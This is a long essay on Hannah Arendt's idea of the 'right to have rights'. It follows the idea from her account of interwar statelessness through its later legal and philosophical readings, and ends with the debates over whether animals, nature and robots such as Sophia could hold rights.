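# Hannah Arendt's "right to have rights" and whether AI systems could hold rights

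## What Arendt argued about rights and political membership, 1943–1963

The political theorist Hannah Arendt (1906–1975) used the phrase "right to have rights" for the claim to belong to an organised community that can guarantee a person's other rights. She developed the idea from the experience of the millions of Europeans who lost their nationality between the world wars. They found that the human rights they supposedly had from birth gave them very little protection once no state recognised them as nationals. Later writers have applied the phrase to animals, nature, robots and artificial intelligence (AI) systems. How well it applies to them depends on exactly what Arendt thought stateless people had lost. She never set this out as a systematic theory, so readers have to piece it together from one long historical chapter and two later books.

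Arendt had been stateless herself. She was a German Jew who fled in 1933 to France, where she worked to get refugee Jewish children into Palestine, according to the author's note in *The Portable Hannah Arendt*. The Nuremberg Laws of 1935 reduced German Jews to nationals without political rights, and the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung, a German political foundation, dates her statelessness from 1937. After Germany invaded France in 1940, she applied for asylum to American officials in Marseilles. The State Department was then discouraging visas for refugees, according to Bunk's *The Right to Have Rights*. She reached the United States in 1941 and published "We Refugees", an essay on Jewish exile, in 1943. In 1951 she became an American citizen and published *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, her study of the Nazi and Stalinist regimes.

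The phrase "right to have rights" is slightly older than *Origins*. DeGooyer and Hunt (2018), in *Nothing but Human*, trace it to a 1949 article, "'The Rights of Man': What Are They?", in a short-lived American labour-movement magazine. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Hannah Arendt* (2019), Arendt wrote an earlier version in 1946 in response to Hermann Broch's project for an "International Bill of Rights". In December 1948, the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a kind of document she thought beside the point, and the English text of her article appeared soon after. She then reused much of it in chapter 9 of *Origins*.

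Her argument makes sense only if we distinguish four things that everyday talk of "rights" runs together. Something has moral status if others ought to consider its interests for its own sake, whatever the law says. A legal person is any entity, such as a human being or a company, that the law treats as able to hold rights or duties in its own name. Citizenship is the legal status of belonging to a particular state. Political membership is a recognised place in a community where one's opinions count and one's actions have effect, which involves more than holding a passport. An entity often has one of these without another. A company can sue, though hardly anyone thinks it has moral status. Most people think a dog does, but it cannot sue. After 1935, German Jews still had a nationality of sorts but had already lost their political membership.

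### How Europeans came to be without a state

Chapter 9 of Arendt's *The Origins of Totalitarianism* opens with the outbreak of the First World War in August 1914, then turns to the peace settlement, which created new nation-states out of Austria-Hungary and parts of the Russian Empire. Arendt puts the population of these states at roughly 100 million and counts about 30 per cent of it as official minorities, who were promised protection under special treaties guaranteed by the League of Nations. She saw this arrangement as an admission that Polish law, for example, by itself existed for Poles, since a German in Poland needed a foreign guarantor for his elementary rights. She wrote that "the nation had conquered the state", meaning that an apparatus that ought to protect everybody on the territory had become the instrument of one people.

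Minorities at least had a country on paper and the right to live and work in it, which the stateless had lost. Governments had begun to cancel the nationality of whole groups, mostly people who had fled a revolution or a civil war. Arendt's list includes millions of Russians, hundreds of thousands each of Armenians and Germans, and more than half a million Spaniards. Before the Second World War, only dictatorships and near-dictatorships did this to citizens by birth, but France had passed the first law of the kind in 1915, against naturalised citizens of enemy origin, and Belgium followed in 1922. Arendt says that almost every country on the Continent passed some new law between the wars that was loose enough to let it get rid of many inhabitants when convenient.

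One of Arendt's footnotes describes a case from a Quaker relief bulletin of March 1943, in which a perplexed field worker in Spain reported on a man born in Berlin to Polish parents. The worker classed him as stateless, but the man claimed to be Ukrainian, and the Russian government was claiming him for service in the Red Army. The footnote omits his name and what happened to him, but it includes enough detail to apply her argument to his case.

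Governments had two remedies for statelessness, repatriation and naturalisation. Repatriation requires a country that will take the person, or at least one where he can safely go. Where there was none, the police smuggled stateless people over the border, the neighbouring police smuggled them back, and the stateless received jail sentences for illegal entry. Naturalisation had always been a procedure for individual cases, and when people applied en masse, governments began to cancel naturalisations they had already granted. Greece had naturalised 1,000 of its 45,000 Armenian refugees by 1928 and cancelled all the naturalisations in 1936. That left the internment camp, which Arendt calls the only "country" the world had to offer the stateless.

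### What exactly they had lost

Arendt acknowledges that people have lost their homes throughout history, but she argues that being unable to find new ones was unprecedented. She calls this a problem "not of space but of political organization". States had divided the whole inhabited earth among themselves, so anyone excluded from one closed community was excluded from all of them.

Losing a government's protection was also all-or-nothing. Citizens abroad keep their legal status because their state has treaties with other states. Arendt observes that even enemy aliens in wartime were better off than the stateless, because they had a government whose agreements covered them. The man in Spain had no such protection, and the only government that asked for him wanted him as a soldier.

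Asylum did not protect most of the new refugees, because states had granted it informally to individuals persecuted for their convictions, and most of the new refugees were persecuted for their race or class. During the war the United States offered asylum to German refugees in France who faced extradition, on condition that they could prove they had done something against the Nazi regime. Very few could, and Arendt adds that these "strangely enough, were not the people who were most in danger".

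This leads to Arendt's best-known test of whether someone is outside the law, which is whether he would gain by breaking it. "If a small burglary is likely to improve his legal position", he has lost his human rights. Suppose the Berlin-born man steals a coat in a country with working courts. The day before, the police could expel or intern him without a hearing, merely for being there. Now he faces a definite charge, can get a lawyer, and will serve the same sentence as any other thief. The law provides for him as long as his trial and sentence last.

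Arendt gives the example of a Japanese-American on the West Coast who happened to be in jail when the army ordered the internment of all Americans of Japanese ancestry. He would have kept his lawyer, and he would not have had to sell his property for very little. Because the man is a citizen, the example shows that the test does not only identify people who lack citizenship. It identifies people whom officials treat without regard to what they have done. A thief is punished for an act, whereas the interned citizen and the stateless refugee have done nothing to cause their treatment and could do nothing lawful to change it.

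Arendt finds that the right the rightless have lost is not on the classic lists of rights. A soldier in wartime loses the right to life, a convict loses liberty, and a whole population in an emergency loses the pursuit of happiness, but nobody says that these people have lost their human rights. Conversely, a refugee in a democratic country's internment camp may eat regularly and speak more freely than the subject of a despotism, yet still be rightless. He eats by charity, since no law obliges anyone to feed him, and his free speech is "a fool's freedom" because nothing he thinks has any bearing on what happens. The Berlin-born man was free to tell every official in Spain that he was Ukrainian, but no institution had to act on it.

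Arendt concludes that the basic loss is of "a place in the world which makes opinions significant and actions effective". She writes that people became aware of two rights only when millions had lost them and could not get them back: "a right to have rights", which she defines as living in "a framework where one is judged by one's actions and opinions", and a right to belong to some kind of organised community. Her definition is more demanding than the slogan activists later made of the phrase. Food, shelter and kindness do not satisfy it, and perhaps a passport does not either, if the holder's words and actions still count for nothing.

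Arendt also thought the order of events mattered. The Nazis first stripped Jews of legal status, then shut them away in ghettos and camps, and began killing them only once they were satisfied that no country would claim them.

Arendt writes that slavery's basic offence was to shut a category of people out even from the possibility of fighting for freedom. Yet she adds that "even slaves still belonged to some sort of human community", because their masters needed, used and exploited their labour, which gave them a distinct place in society. The stateless had no such place, and nobody wanted "even to oppress them".

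Arendt grants that slaves shared the loss to some extent, and she does not claim that they fared better than refugees. But her comparison introduces a second standard of membership, which is whether other people need a person. By that standard a slave is inside the human community and the refugee is outside it. A slave still has no political membership by the first standard, which is whether a person's opinions are significant and actions effective. Arendt does not say how the two standards fit together. The natural reading is that being useful to others keeps a person within human society in the barest sense but confers none of the standing that the right to have rights is about. The Berlin-born man is hard to place by these standards, since the Red Army did have a use for him.

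### Burke, equality and the doubt about humanity

Edmund Burke, the British politician, had attacked the French Declaration of the Rights of Man in 1790. He argued that human rights were an abstraction and that it was wiser to rely on the "rights of an Englishman", inherited like an estate. Arendt saw the fate of the stateless as an "ironical, bitter, and belated confirmation" of his argument. The declarations promised rights to human beings as such, but the promise failed when Europe was full of people who had nothing left except being human: "The world found nothing sacred in the abstract nakedness of being human." The refugees saw this themselves, and they insisted on being Poles or Jews or Germans and hardly ever appealed to the Rights of Man. The societies that appealed to those rights on their behalf reminded Arendt, in their language and composition, of societies for the prevention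 of cruelty to animals.

It is unclear how far Arendt agrees with Burke. She grants his view "pragmatic soundness" and cites Israel, where people regained human rights by founding a nation-state. But some pages earlier she records that this solution made another 700,000 to 800,000 people, the Arab refugees, stateless. German Jews also had an inheritance of national rights until a government abolished it by decree. Burke is right that people fall back on national rights, but he has little to offer those whose own nation has taken these rights away.

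In borrowing from Burke, Arendt also takes on his "naked savage". She compares the rightless to tribal peoples who, she claims, "live and die without leaving any trace". This claim is contemptuous, and it is inconsistent with her remark earlier in the chapter that even "savages" lived in some kind of social order.

Arendt argues that people have to make one another equal. They are born with different bodies, talents and origins, and private life can cope with these differences through friendship and love, but public life needs equals. "We are not born equal", she writes; we become so "on the strength of our decision to guarantee ourselves mutually equal rights". Tsao, a scholar of her political thought, compares this with Hegel's view that citizens make full agency possible by recognising one another's rights through the institutions of a state. On that reading, rights not only protect people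 from interference but are part of what makes them agents.

A decision that makes some people equals can leave others out, and Arendt does not say in the passage whom a group has to include. She does see the danger. She says modern nation-states so often insist on ethnic homogeneity because they hope to get rid of differences that arouse hatred and that political action cannot change. On this account, the Berlin-born man becomes anybody's equal only when some community decides to include him, and he has no means of making it do so. Her readers disagree about what sort of claim the first "right" in "the right to have rights" could then be.

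Arendt uses the phrase "right to have rights" in only one other passage, and DeGooyer and Hunt point out that she added this use for the revised edition of 1958. There she reasons that if nature and history can no longer ground rights, humanity itself should guarantee every individual's right to belong to it. But "it is by no means certain whether this is possible," she writes, because international law still consists of agreements between sovereign states, which had themselves expelled people, and no authority exists above them.

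A world government would not settle it either. Once people equate what is right with what is good for some whole, the size of the whole makes no difference. A highly organised humanity might one day conclude by majority vote that it would be better off liquidating some of its parts. Better treaties or courts would not remove this problem of principle, but they could still do a good deal for the man in Spain. A body with the power to make one state admit him would have been enough.

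### Action and the legal mask

Chapter 9 relies heavily on the word "action" without explaining it. Arendt explained it seven years later in *The Human Condition* (1958), where she divided active life into three kinds of activity. Labour keeps the body and the species alive, and has to be repeated every day because people consume what it produces. Work makes durable things, such as tables, buildings and works of art, which together form a world that outlasts its makers. Action takes place between people through words and deeds, without material things as an intermediary.

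Action depends on what Arendt calls plurality, "the fact that men, not Man, live on the earth". All people are alike in being human, yet no one is the same as anyone who ever lived or will live. If people were "endlessly reproducible repetitions of the same model", action would be a pointless luxury, since their behaviour would follow from general laws. Action also depends on natality, her word for the fact that newcomers keep arriving in the world by birth, each able to begin something that nobody could have predicted. The novelty of a birth makes itself felt, she says, "only because the newcomer possesses the capacity of beginning something anew". This capacity is what matters for politics, although every being she knew to have it had arrived by birth.

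Arendt argues that people show who they are, as distinct from what they are, through action and speech. The "what" is a list of qualities, talents and failings that others might share. The "who" appears only to other people, often stays hidden from the person concerned, and survives as a life story. She thinks we know better who Socrates was than who Aristotle was, although Socrates wrote nothing and we have Aristotle's opinions at length. Showing who one is requires other people, because "to be isolated is to be deprived of the capacity to act".

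In the case of the man in Spain, the loss described in chapter 9 was that officials knew a great deal about "what" he was (Berlin, Polish parents, no papers), but he had no setting in which "who" he was could appear. Arendt had already described the same loss among people with full papers. She argued that when a white community sees a Black person as Black and nothing else, it explains all his deeds as "necessary" effects of some racial quality, and he loses his freedom of action along with his right to equality.

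Arendt did not intend any of this as a definition of human nature. In *The Human Condition* she denies that life without the three activities, or even without thought and reason, would no longer be human, and she doubts that anyone but a god could know what human nature is. She therefore has no list of properties that would qualify a being for membership. She describes conditions under which beings who live among others can act, and all the beings in her account are human.

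The Latin word *persona* first meant the mask that ancient actors wore. In *On Revolution* (1963), Arendt emphasizes that the mask had two functions, replacing the actor's own face and letting his voice sound through. Roman lawyers took over the word for the part that a citizen plays before the law. On this view, a bearer of rights and duties that the law has created enters the courtroom, while the natural human being stays behind the mask. Someone without this legal mask, such as a slave in Arendt's example, is only a human being, *homo* in the old sense, outside the law and politically irrelevant.

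She thought the French revolutionaries had made this mistake on a large scale. In their hunt for hypocrites they tore off every mask, including the legal one, and the Terror made people equal by leaving them all unprotected. Her mature objection to the French Declaration is the same. On her reading, the American bills of rights limited a political power that already existed, while the French Declaration tried to derive political power from people's natural needs and so neglected the artificial status that protects them.

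Because the mask is artificial, the law can put it on things that have no face. Arendt says it can go to groups, to corporations, and even to "a common and continuing purpose", like the one that owns the property of an Oxford college. She does not spell out that in such cases the mask still protects, but the voice that sounds through it is that of the people who act for the college.

In 1951 Arendt counted slaves as part of the human community because others used their labour, but in 1963 she placed them outside the law and the body politic because they had no *persona*, or legal personality. Both claims can be true of the same person. If they are, neither being useful to a society nor having legal personality is the same as having a place where one's opinions count.

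## How readers contested the idea and extended it beyond humans, 1958–2024

U.S. Chief Justice Earl Warren used the phrase "right to have rights" in two opinions on the same day in 1958, without naming Arendt in either. Both cases concerned men born in America whose government had declared that they were no longer citizens.

The plaintiff in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Perez v. Brownell* was born in El Paso, Texas, in 1909, and his Mexican-born parents took him to Mexico when he was ten or eleven. He came back to work on the railways in 1943 and 1944 and on farms in 1952. When the authorities ordered him deported as an illegal alien, he sued to be declared a citizen by birth. But he had voted in a Mexican election, and a 1940 statute took citizenship from any American who voted in a foreign political election. Five of the nine justices upheld the statute and held that it applied whether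 or not he had meant to give up his citizenship. They reasoned that Congress has power over foreign relations, and that a vote cast abroad embarrasses the government only because the voter is American, so ending his citizenship ends the problem.

Warren dissented, writing that citizenship is "nothing less than the right to have rights" and that a government that owes its existence to its citizens has no power to take their citizenship away. He accepted that people could give up citizenship by their own conduct, such as by transferring their allegiance to another state.

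In *Trop v. Dulles*, the other case the U.S. Supreme Court decided that day, Warren's side won. Trop was an army private who escaped from a stockade in Casablanca in 1944. He was gone less than a day and was walking back when he willingly got into an army truck. A court-martial convicted him of desertion, and in 1952 the government refused him a passport because deserters with a dishonourable discharge lost their nationality. The army estimated that about 7,000 soldiers and airmen had become stateless this way during the Second World War.

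Writing for four justices, Warren held that the Eighth Amendment, which forbids cruel and unusual punishments, bars the state from taking away citizenship as a punishment. A person punished this way "has lost the right to have rights", he wrote, because any country may grant him some rights but none has to. Justice Brennan supplied the fifth vote on the separate ground that making deserters stateless had too little to do with waging war, so no majority adopted Warren's statement. Brennan also remarked that a man in Trop's position might work, marry and raise a family with only minor inconvenience. Warren answered that the threat alone made the punishment intolerable, which is close to Arendt's point about the well-fed refugee who eats by charity.

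For decades many people believed that Warren had coined the phrase. According to DeGooyer and Hunt, the justices consulted a lower-court opinion that cited a 1955 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, and that article quoted the phrase from *Origins*. The published opinions support much of this account. Warren's dissent in *Perez* cites the Yale article in a footnote two sentences after the phrase. In *Trop* he quotes Chief Judge Clark's appeals-court dissent in the same case, in which Clark called the article "masterful" and adopted its conclusions. DeGooyer and Hunt connect the lower-court opinion with *Perez*, although Clark wrote his in *Trop*, but this hardly affects their case. Warren's debt to Arendt is documented but indirect, and none of this evidence shows that he had read her.

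The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Perez* in *Afroyim v. Rusk* (1967), a case about a naturalised American who had voted in Israel. According to the Oxford University Press textbook *American Constitutionalism*, five of the nine justices held that citizens cannot lose their citizenship without their consent.

Warren, however, had narrowed the idea by equating the right to have rights with citizenship. The interned Japanese-American in Arendt's example was a citizen and was still treated without regard to anything he had done. Warren's reasoning also applies only to people who already belong. It bars a government from expelling its own citizens but gives the Berlin-born man in Spain no claim on any government.

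### What grounds the first right

Arendt held that people can count on rights only as members of a community, and also that there is a right to become a member. These claims are hard to combine, because if rights come only from membership, an outsider has no right to be let in.

The political theorist Seyla Benhabib has given the most influential answer, beginning with a book on Arendt in 1996. She thinks the word "right" has two meanings in the phrase. The first "right" is a moral claim on humanity as a whole to treat every human being as belonging to some group and entitled to its protection. The second refers to legal entitlements, which exist among people who already share a legal order and owe one another duties. A moral claim can be valid before any legislature or court recognises it, so her reading removes the contradiction.

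Arendt never says what the moral claim rests on. Benhabib finds this disquieting and, openly going beyond textual interpretation, grounds the claim in Kant's view that each human being is a free, rational agent and therefore an end in itself. She also describes the right as one that people have simply as members of the human species. These two foundations cover the same beings for most purposes, but not always. A newborn child is human but not yet a rational agent, and a rational agent that was artificial or belonged to another species would have the right only on the Kantian foundation.

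DeGooyer and Hunt object that this turns the right to have rights back into a traditional human right, the kind whose failure Arendt had described. Benhabib replies that the world has changed since 1951. The Universal Declaration, the Refugee Convention and bodies such as the European Court of Human Rights now provide a forum above the state in which non-citizens can press claims. She concedes that states often behave as if control over their borders were an unlimited privilege.

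Her reply has some force, since Arendt wrote before most of these institutions existed. But they still depend largely on treaties between states, and that dependence was why Arendt doubted that humanity could guarantee rights. Stern (2024), in *The Perplexities of the Rights of Nature*, adds that humanity is not a community whose members owe one another enforceable duties. Benhabib can explain why it was wrong to turn the Berlin-born man away, but she has more trouble explaining which country had to take him.

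The philosopher Judith Butler reads the first right as a right to appear in public among others, which people exercise by acting together politically. Stern contrasts this reading with Benhabib's. On Butler's reading, stateless people who occupy a square to demand papers would already be exercising the right that the law denies them. They would not need prior permission, but they would still depend on others to respond. If the authorities waited for them to leave, the demonstrators would have had what Arendt called a fool's freedom.

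### Rancière's dilemma

In "Who Is the Subject of the Rights of Man?" (2004), the French philosopher Jacques Rancière charges Arendt with making human rights either empty or redundant. They are empty if they belong to people who are merely human, because on Arendt's account such people have no rights. If they belong to citizens, who already have rights, the doctrine is a tautology. Rancière calls this an "ontological trap" and considers it to be of Arendt's own making. As Stern reports the charge, Arendt turns the difference between a legal person and a mere human being into a difference between two kinds of being, which removes the second kind from politics.

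Arendt could accept much of the dilemma as a description of Europe between the wars. It counts against her only if she thought that situation was unavoidable, and her own account suggests otherwise, since governments had taken away the refugees' place in the world by decree and could have restored it the same way. Rancière also traces the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben's division between bare biological life and political life back to Arendt. Stern cites a 2012 article by the political theorist Ayten Gündoğdu that questions that connection. Gündoğdu reads Arendt as criticising the terms in which people discuss rights and citizenship, without wanting to give up either.

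Stern herself grants Rancière's main point, that "human" has never been a neutral biological label and that people have always used it to admit some and exclude others. But she argues that the puzzle remains, because the law still claims to protect someone who existed before the law did, and still has to speak for them from a position outside every actual legal order.

Lida Maxwell, who co-wrote the 2018 book *The Right to Have Rights*, softens the dilemma in a statement that Astra Taylor collected from the book's contributors. She suggests that we "have" rights in the way that we "have" a party or a conference, by staging them together. People bring such a right about by demanding it, so it is neither a possession that citizens already hold nor an empty promise to everyone else. Rancière still has a point about Arendt's tone. She describes the stateless almost entirely through what others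 did to them, and in chapter 9 she says little about how they might have changed their position by acting together.

### Whose right it is

The 2018 book examines the phrase one part at a time. DeGooyer writes on "the right", Maxwell on "to have", and the historian Samuel Moyn on "rights". Alastair Hunt addresses "of whom?", a question the phrase leaves open. According to Taylor, who wrote the afterword, Hunt explicitly extends the analysis to non-human animals.

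Hunt starts from the premise that rights do not depend on biology. People have them only as members of a political community, which individuals create by acting together. If that is true of humans, a claimant's species cannot settle whether it can have rights. Hunt adds that existing members have often been surprised when newcomers joined, and he judges a community by whether it welcomes those who need membership because they have no rights.

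Animals plainly need protection that only a community can provide, so they would be candidates for membership if need were the criterion. It is much less clear that they would qualify if the criterion were the ability to act in concert with us in Arendt's sense. An advocate for animals has to argue either that need is enough or that Arendt defined action too narrowly.

### Animals that appear to one another

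In *Animal Trouble* (2024), Gündoğdu draws on *The Life of the Mind*, the study of thinking that Arendt left unfinished at her death. Gündoğdu uses Arendt's account of appearance in that book to argue against its claims about human superiority.

Arendt's account draws on the Swiss zoologist Adolf Portmann, who rejected the idea that an animal's form serves only its survival. In hummingbirds, for example, the visible parts of the feathers shimmer in many colours, while the covered parts do not. Portmann reasoned that this difference would be hard to explain if feathers were only for warmth. He concluded that such surfaces are "organs to be looked at", which have their meaning in relation to an eye. Arendt generalised the point, arguing that every living thing has an urge to show itself and depends on others to perceive it and so confirm that it is real.

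In *The Life of the Mind*, Arendt changed two of her older ideas. She had reserved both the world and plurality for humans in *The Human Condition*, but now she wrote that animals too are "of the world" and that plurality is "the law of the earth".

Arendt still ranked humans above other animals. Animals, she wrote, have self-display, which shows whatever properties they have. Humans also have self-presentation, a conscious choice of which image to show, and only a being that can make this choice can be a hypocrite. Gündoğdu has two main replies. First, Arendt herself compares seeing through an animal's camouflage to unmasking a hypocrite. Portmann described crabs that fix pieces of sponge to their bodies and called it a "deliberate masquerade". Second, a self that decides in advance how to appear is the kind of hidden inner author that Arendt argues against throughout the book. Such a self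 also fits badly with *The Human Condition*, where actors never control what their deeds will come to mean.

The second reply, about the hidden author, is better than the first. As Gündoğdu explains, Portmann's crab is "deliberate" in the sense that its disguise is aimed at an observer. Natural selection could produce such a disguise without any crab choosing it, whereas Arendt meant conscious choice. The second reply does not depend on what crabs can do, and it shows that Arendt cannot base human superiority on deliberate self-presentation without weakening her own theory of action.

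Gündoğdu takes up Arendt's comparison between refugee charities and societies for the prevention of cruelty to animals, and suggests that both reduced a question of justice to one of relieving pain. Laws against cruelty allow an animal to be kept captive as long as captivity does not cause it pain. Campaigns for animal personhood go further, but they usually argue from capacities that animals share with us, which favours great apes over animals less like humans. Gündoğdu prefers Arendt's idea of the persona, the legal mask. If the law confers personhood without requiring any inner property, it can confer personhood on animals too.

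Gündoğdu argues that giving animals legal personality is justified by a political recognition that humans and animals share a world in which they appear and respond to one another. This comes close to bringing back a qualifying property, since only beings that perceive and respond can share a world in this sense, but the property shows in how creatures relate to one another. She makes a strong case that Arendt's late work cannot support a sharp line between humans and animals, and that nothing in the idea of a legal mask excludes animals. She does not show that an animal with legal personality would have political membership. A guardian would still have to speak for the animal, so the opinion that counted would be the guardian's.

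She does not treat machines as claimants. She uses the word "mechanism" for what people wrongly take animals to be, and her shared world belongs to living things. In a footnote, she suggests that the idea of the mask could help non-human nature more broadly, because that idea does not depend on sentience.

### The rights of nature and the view from nowhere

Stern is more doubtful about such extensions. She begins with the legal scholar Christopher Stone, who proposed in 1972 that forests, rivers and "the natural environment as a whole" should have rights, with court-appointed guardians to sue for them. That same year, Justice William O. Douglas, who had joined Warren's opinions in both 1958 cases, endorsed the proposal in a dissent about a planned Disney ski resort in Sequoia National Forest.

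Stern argues that this was less radical than it looked. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes defined a person as someone whose words or actions count either as his own or as representing those of another man or "any other thing". A person in this sense plays a part, and the thing represented need not be human, or even alive. John Locke later introduced the picture of a person as a single continuous consciousness. Stern mentions artificial intelligence only here, remarking in passing that debates about it often overlook Hobbes's account.

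So the law can give a forest a mask without contradiction. Stern worries about enforcement, and she turns to Arendt's remark that the declarations of human rights dealt with an abstract human being "who seemed to exist nowhere". Actual refugees always existed somewhere, but on Stern's reading the drafters had to speak from nowhere, as if from a sphere above all nations. Stern connects this with a passage in *The Human Condition* about Archimedes, who said he could move the earth if he had a place to stand. Arendt thought modern scientists had learned to treat the earth as though they stood outside it, and called the result "earth alienation".

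Stern argues that giving legal rights to the whole environment repeats the mistake. Courts and legislatures are inside the environment and depend on it, but when they grant standing to everything around them, they speak as if they were outside it. They also separate the right from any particular setting in which someone could enforce it. She cites Ecuador, which wrote rights of nature into its constitution in 2008 yet left its Indigenous citizens unable to veto companies' projects on the land they live on. She also points out that the US Endangered Species Act of 1973 protects an animal only because its kind is disappearing. In Arendt's terms, the protection depends on "what" the animal is, regardless of "who" it is.

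The parallel is illuminating, but it does not fully support Stern's conclusion. It is strongest against rights for nature as a whole. A particular river with a named guardian and a court that will hear the case has a definite place in a legal order, which Arendt's stateless people lacked. Another, simpler explanation for Ecuador's trouble is that the constitution gave nature rights without giving the people on the land a veto.

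Stern also claims that Arendt is less human-centred than her reputation suggests. Arendt held that merely being human gives nobody access to politics, and Stern infers that politics, for her, is not tied to humanity as such. This does not follow, because being human could be necessary for access to politics without being sufficient. The man in Spain did not get a hearing by being human, but that does not show that a nonhuman being could have had one.

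## Robot citizenship and the dispute over robot rights, 2017–2024

On 25 October 2017, Saudi Arabia declared a robot called Sophia a citizen at an investment conference in Riyadh. The Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics had built Sophia with a silicone face meant to resemble Audrey Hepburn's. DW's *Saudi Arabia grants robot citizenship* (2017) reports that the kingdom claimed to be the first country to make a robot a citizen. The World's *Saudi Arabia has a new citizen* describes how Andrew Ross Sorkin, an American television host, awarded the citizenship on stage. The robot thanked the kingdom for "this unique distinction".

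Nobody specified what rights came with Sophia's citizenship. The World asked Hanson Robotics but had received no reply when its article appeared. Benedikter, in Cato Unbound's *Citizen Robot*, thought the award could mean anything from full legal equality with humans to a symbol without legal effect. He wondered whether anyone could still own Sophia, since nobody may buy or sell a citizen. He also pointed out that Saudi law officially barred non-Muslims from citizenship, which seemed to trouble neither the robot's owners nor the Saudi rulers. Kristian Coates Ulrichsen, a Middle East specialist at Rice University, told The World that the award was mostly public relations aimed at the technology investors the crown prince was courting.

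Hadeel Shaikh, a Saudi woman, told Reuters it hurt "that a robot has citizenship and my daughter doesn't". Her four-year-old daughter had a Lebanese father, and Saudi Arabia did not grant citizenship to the children of women married to foreigners. The World reported that foreign workers could not become citizens either, however long they stayed.

The girl may have had her father's nationality, so she was not necessarily stateless. But the kingdom was withholding a definite legal status from her. Officials could grant Sophia citizenship on a stage because it carried no known rights or duties and so committed them to nothing.

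*Human Indignity* (2018) turned this kind of complaint into a general argument against legal personality for AI. It points out that the legal route it discusses sets no minimum level of intelligence, so a program made of a few "if" statements could gain a right to free speech that some governments deny their citizens. That would be insulting, but those governments are responsible for the injury, and refusing rights to the program would not give those citizens any rights.

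### Whether Sophia was a member of anything

By Arendt's standard, a member of a community has a place where their opinions are significant and their actions effective. Sophia's opinions did get attention. The robot was soon campaigning for women's rights in Saudi Arabia, according to ASME's *Do Robots Deserve Legal Rights?*. But Avila Negri (2021), in *Robot as Legal Person*, writes that Sophia follows a simple algorithm and that most of its statements come from text prepared beforehand. A writer for the World Economic Forum (2017) asked whether Sophia or its manufacturer would decide how the robot voted. Arendt described legal personality as a mask through which a voice sounds, and in Sophia's case the voice was the company's.

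The vote may be the wrong test for a Saudi citizen, though. Benedikter observes that a democracy, where every citizen has a vote, has to care who becomes a citizen, while a state ruled by a few people does not. Many human Saudis would also fall short if membership required political influence. They differed from Sophia in a more basic way, because a court could try them for their own actions.

Arendt's burglary test clarifies the difference. The Berlin-born man in Spain would improve his legal position by stealing a coat. If Sophia took one, the police would question Hanson Robotics. The robot would gain nothing from the crime, but the law still covered it only as property, not as a citizen. Its owner could sue anyone who damaged it. In that respect Sophia was safer than the man in Spain, but the citizenship ceremony did not add to that safety.

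Many commentators at the time attributed Sophia's lack of standing to the limits of machines. Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, told The World in 2017 that robots were "much dumber than insects" and could not make use of rights. In 2018 Rachel Lomasky argued that AI systems could not adapt their knowledge to new tasks. Cato Unbound's *Much Ado about Robots* (2018) summarized her essay as saying that if citizenship required general intelligence, "we are a long way away from a robot republic". Darling and Lomasky were describing the machines of those years. By January 2026, Chesterman was writing in *From Slaves to Synths?* about language models that compose essays and simulate empathy fluently.

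Greater ability would have removed only one of the obstacles Sophia faced. The robot would still have needed an institution that was obliged to respond to it. The man in Spain could reason, speak and argue as well as the officials who questioned him, but he had no place where those abilities mattered.

### Electronic persons in Europe

The European Parliament considered a different status for robots in the same year. In a 2016 report, its Committee on Legal Affairs had asked whether robots were natural persons, legal persons, animals or objects, or needed a new category, according to Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2017). On 16 February 2017, Parliament adopted a resolution urging the European Commission to consider a specific legal status for robots. As Chesterman describes it, the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for damage they caused.

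The idea was meant to solve a problem of liability. When a system that learns from experience injures someone, it can be hard to show that the programmer, manufacturer or operator was at fault. If the machine itself were liable, the victim would at least have someone to sue. Chesterman objects that the manufacturer could then tell the victim to collect from the machine, which is useless if the machine owns nothing. Companies can abuse limited liability too, but courts can sometimes hold the people behind them liable. He would rather impose strict duties of oversight on the people responsible and require them to have the money to pay for harm. Commerce doesn't need the new status either, since the law already treats a contract made by software as binding on the person who uses it.

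More than 250 scientists, engineers and AI professionals signed an open letter against the proposal. The philosopher David Gunkel, a leading advocate of taking robot rights seriously, summarises their position as the view that robots are only tools, however autonomous they appear. Gunkel (2020) attributes the resolution to the Commission, but it was Parliament's. It only asked the Commission to consider the idea, and the Commission never proposed it as law. In October 2020, Parliament said in a resolution on liability for AI that AI systems did not need legal personality.

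Neither Sophia's citizenship nor the electronic personhood proposed in Europe amounts to political membership. Sophia was given the title of citizen without any clear legal personality, and the European proposal would have made robots legal persons but not citizens. The proposal at least had a definite purpose, and Arendt's account of the *persona* leaves room for it, because a legal mask can be given to anything when doing so is legally useful. But that purpose was the payment of damages, so a robot would have had duties towards people without any claim to belong among them.

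### The relational approach

Academic interest in robot rights is much older than Sophia. Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, quotes the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who warned in 1964 that "the civil rights of robots" might become a problem sooner than anyone expected. Most discussion since then has been about whether a machine could be conscious or feel pain. Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, instead take a relational approach, in which an entity's standing depends on how others encounter and treat it, not on its inner properties. *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* presents this approach as an alternative to arguing either that robots can be wronged or that they are moral persons.

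Coeckelbergh argues that people disagree about which property matters for moral status, cannot be certain that another being has it, and cannot draw sharp boundaries between kinds of being. Gunkel relies on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom we are under an obligation when we encounter another's face, before we know anything about what lies behind it. If that is right, we have to decide how to respond to a robot before we can settle what it is.

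Gunkel also insists that robot rights need not be human rights. In his 2020 essay he uses the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld's division of rights into claims, powers, privileges and immunities, and argues that a robot could have one of them without the others. His example comes from two French lawyers, Alain and Jérémy Bensoussan, who proposed giving household robots a right to privacy to protect the family's data. A robot could have that right without having the right to vote. Gunkel writes that he cannot say whether robots should have rights at all.

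Gunkel's essay does not mention Arendt, but the relational approach resembles hers in some ways. Arendt also refuses to list properties that qualify a being for rights, and thinks people become equals by deciding to treat one another as equals. Smith (2023), in a review of Gunkel's later book *Person, Thing, Robot*, notes that "person" comes from the Latin *persona*, a history Arendt used in *On Revolution*. The two views differ on action. For Arendt, a being shows who it is by what it says and does, so it is not enough that others respond to it warmly.

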